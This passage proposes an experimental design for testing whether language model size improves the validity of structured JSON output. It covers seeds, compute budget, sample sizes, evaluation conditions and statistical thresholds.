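The cleanest design is a new set of training runs. A research group could train models with 100 million, 300 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 10 billion parameters, all on the same 200 billion tokens of text and code. The largest model would then get 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the rule of thumb. Five seeds at each size would make 25 runs. All the models would be dense and share a tokeniser. The group would tune the learning rate separately for each size, then give every model the same instruction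 tuning.

Training each model size with five random seeds makes it possible to tell an effect of size from luck. If runs of the same size differ by a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the difference between the averages of two sizes has a standard error of √(2/5), or about 0.6 points. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter per training token, so the 25 runs would take about 8.6 × 10²² operations. At 400 trillion useful operations per second, that is about 60,000 hours on one graphics processor, which a large AI company could easily afford but which would be expensive for a university.

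The test could reasonably use 2,000 prompts, with five inputs for each of 400 schemas. If results for the same schema have a correlation of 0.3, these prompts carry as much information as about 900 independent ones. A model with 95 percent validity would then have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The schemas should range from a few fields to several hundred, because the larger models would probably all score close to 100 percent on small records.

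Every model would answer under the same conditions:

- three differently worded prompts, with the results for all three reported;
- runs with and without constrained decoding;
- full-precision weights and a length limit that almost no answer reaches;
- separate scores for syntactic validity, schema validity, domain validity and correctness;
- repeated sampling on a smaller set of open-ended tasks, to measure realism against real data.

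The group should decide before the test which differences would matter in practice. To claim saturation, it would have to show that the gain from 3 to 10 billion parameters is smaller than, say, 1 point, because a failure to find a significant gain could just mean the test was too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets such limits in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference if the method works.

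The result would cover only one corpus and one training recipe. Repeating the 25 runs with a different share of code and JSON in the training data would show whether the benefit of size depends on that share. Another set of runs, with 20 training tokens per parameter at every size, would show how much more validity improves when the data grows with the model.

A group that can't train its own models could test released ones from eight families, with three sizes in each. This gives 24 pairs in which both models come from the same family. If size made no difference, the larger model would do better in about 12 pairs, and it would have to do better in at least 18 for a p-value below 5 percent. The group should choose families whose makers disclose the number of training tokens and used the same number at every size. Otherwise, the larger model could do better in all 24 pairs because it was trained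 on more text.
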